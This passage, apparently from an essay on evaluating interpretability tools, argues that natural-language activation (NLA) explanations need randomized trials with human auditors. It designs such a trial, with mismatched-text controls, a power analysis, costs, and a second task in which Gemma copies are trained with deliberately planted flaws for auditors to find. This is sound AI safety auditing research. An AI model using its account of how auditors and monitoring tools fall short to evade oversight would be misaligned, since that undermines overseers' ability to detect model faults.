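Moshkovitz and colleagues would not demand such tests from everyone. Their position paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, mainly criticizes methods that promise to help people, and it exempts research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account, Srinivas (2026), one of the position paper's lead authors, adds that a paper isn't bad just because it misses some items on their checklist, and that their own papers miss some too. He is stricter about claims that are hard to refute, which he thinks researchers should consider removing.

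In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun argue that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a task it improves and describe how people would use it. They say researchers should then measure the improvement in a randomized experiment and compare it with the best performance the task allows. Without that comparison, a small improvement could mean either that the explanation was poor or that the task left little room for any explanation to help.

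Many explanations are calculated entirely from a model's input and output. This approach implies that an ideally rational reader who already had both and knew how they relate to the right answer would learn nothing from such an explanation. It can help only by making information easier for imperfect readers to use. Much the same is true of NLA texts, because the transcript and the model's weights together determine every activation. Someone who had the transcript and knew exactly how the model works would not need the texts, so their value depends on who reads them.

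One commenter on Hullman's post objects to judging explanations only by whether they improve decisions. A radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a system that comes without explanations, so explanations could be valuable for getting a good system into use. Researchers can measure this too, by recording whether radiologists use the system more when it comes with explanations, and whether the extra use is justified.

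The exception for science is reasonable when a paper's only claim is about how a network works. But scientific understanding is still something people have, so the paper should at least show that researchers outside the team can use its explanations to predict something, which is a level 3 test. The exception ends once someone relies on the method to make a decision. The NLA paper might qualify for the exception, but Anthropic cites NLA readings in system cards to support statements about a model's motives. An organization that relies on a tool this way should test whether it helps, even if the tool's inventors never promised that it would.

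Models already did the audits in the NLA paper, and no person could read an NLA text for every position in a long transcript. Some would argue that models will soon be the main readers, so tests with people will no longer matter. If so, Karvonen and colleagues tested the right kind of reader, and the tools did not help. Tests on one model also don't show whether the tools help others, since access to the same NLA hardly affected Opus but lowered Gemini's AUROC by 0.14.

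People would still have to decide whether to release a model, and quotations from an NLA might make an agent's report more persuasive than it should be. Researchers could test this by giving people reports on models with known faults and removing the quotations from some of them.

### A randomized trial with auditors

A trial could directly measure whether NLA texts help people who audit models, such as safety researchers and staff at outside evaluators. The main task would use claims about Gemma-3-27B from the data that Karvonen and colleagues released, because the answers come from measurements and an NLA for this model is public. They had 4,433 claims from 1,408 investigations before the final filters, so there are plenty to choose from. The researchers would pick 300 transcripts at random, without looking at any NLA texts, and take two suitable claims from each.

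| Condition | What auditors see | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The transcript alone | Everyone, for half of their transcripts |
| NLA | The transcript and up to three NLA texts | Half of the auditors, for their other transcripts |
| Mismatched | The transcript and up to three NLA texts from another transcript on the same subject | The remaining auditors, for their other transcripts |

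Auditors open an NLA text by clicking on a word in the transcript. In the mismatched condition, the text comes from about the same point in the other transcript. No auditor gets both real and mismatched texts, because someone who noticed a few that didn't fit might stop trusting the real ones. Every auditor works without texts half of the time, so the researchers can compare each auditor's two scores. When auditors differ in skill, this is more precise than comparing one auditor with another. The researchers randomly choose which transcripts come with texts and which half an auditor does first. At the end, auditors guess whether their texts were real.

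For each claim, auditors give the probability that the edit changes the behavior. The trial has three outcomes:

- **Accuracy.** This is the share of claims an auditor gets right, counting a probability of 50% or more as "true". The researchers should also report it separately for edits that matter and edits that don't, because NLA texts might simply make auditors answer "no effect" more often, as they did with Opus.
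- **Calibration.** The Brier score from the last section penalizes misplaced confidence. An auditor who is right 75% of the time scores 0.19 by always being 75% sure and a worse 0.21 by always being 90% sure.
- **Time.** If the texts double the time per transcript, an auditor could have read a second transcript instead. For questions like these, running the experiment is a serious alternative too, since a full CHIVE investigation cost about $2.

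A pilot should first check that there is room for improvement. If auditors are right 95% of the time from the transcript alone, no tool can help them much. The highest accuracy they could reach in practice is also below 100%, because nobody could predict the effects of some edits without running them.

To estimate the sample size, suppose each auditor reads 48 transcripts, half of them with texts, and so gives 48 answers with texts and 48 without. Suppose also that auditors get 70% right without texts, slightly less than Opus, and that the benefit varies between auditors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the answers are independent, the variance of one auditor's gain is:

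2 × (70 × 30 / 48) + 5² = 112.5

The first part is luck, and the standard deviation is about 10.6 points. The benefit will also vary between transcripts, here with an assumed standard deviation of 15 points. With n auditors in the NLA group and 300 transcripts, the standard error of the average gain is about:

√(112.5/n + 15²/300)

| Auditors in the NLA group | Smallest gain the trial would detect 80% of the time | 95% margin of error |
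|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 points | ±6.8 points |
| 25 | 6.4 points | ±4.5 points |
| 50 | 4.8 points | ±3.4 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points | ±2.7 points |

Fifty auditors in each group, or 100 in all, would be enough to detect a 5-point gain over the transcript alone. The comparison between real and mismatched texts is less precise and could reliably detect only differences of about 6.4 points or more.

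The trial needs a second task that is closer to an investigation, because an auditor with access to the model could run the edits. The researchers would train several copies of Gemma, each on data with a different known flaw, such as half-translated examples. Auditors would spend an hour on transcripts from one copy without texts and an hour on transcripts from another copy with them, and write down what they think went wrong with each. Graders would compare each answer with the known flaw without knowing whether the auditor had the texts. With 50 auditors in the NLA group, this task could reliably detect only a large improvement, such as a rise from 40% to 67% in the share of flaws found.

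The main task takes 4.8 hours, at four minutes per transcript without texts and eight minutes with them. The second task and an hour of training bring each auditor's time to about eight hours. Paying 100 auditors $100 an hour would cost $80,000, about 40 times as much as paying the participants in the proposed study of visual explanations. Recruiting 100 people with the right experience may be harder than raising the money.

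Before collecting data, the researchers should state the smallest gain worth having. Suppose they choose 5 points because reading the texts takes so long. The main result counts against the NLA if the whole 95% interval lies below 5 points. With 50 auditors in the NLA group, this happens when the observed gain is less than 1.6 points. If the texts make no real difference, there is an 82% chance of this result. An observed gain between 1.6 and 3.4 points would be inconclusive, because the interval would include both zero and 5.

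A larger gain could also count against the NLA. If accuracy rose by 6 points with both real and mismatched texts, the content of the real texts probably didn't cause the gain, and auditors may just have spent longer on the transcripts. If auditors with real texts got more answers right but were also wrong more often when they were 90% sure, the tool could be dangerous in an audit where one confident mistake decides the outcome.

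The two tasks are probably biased in opposite directions. The edits favor the transcript, because their causes are usually visible in it, while the planted flaws favor the NLA, because narrow training tends to leave traces in the activations. If the NLA failed to help only with the edits, its supporters could reasonably reply that it was never meant for such questions. But its supporters would need to name a job it does help people do if it also failed to help them find the planted flaws.
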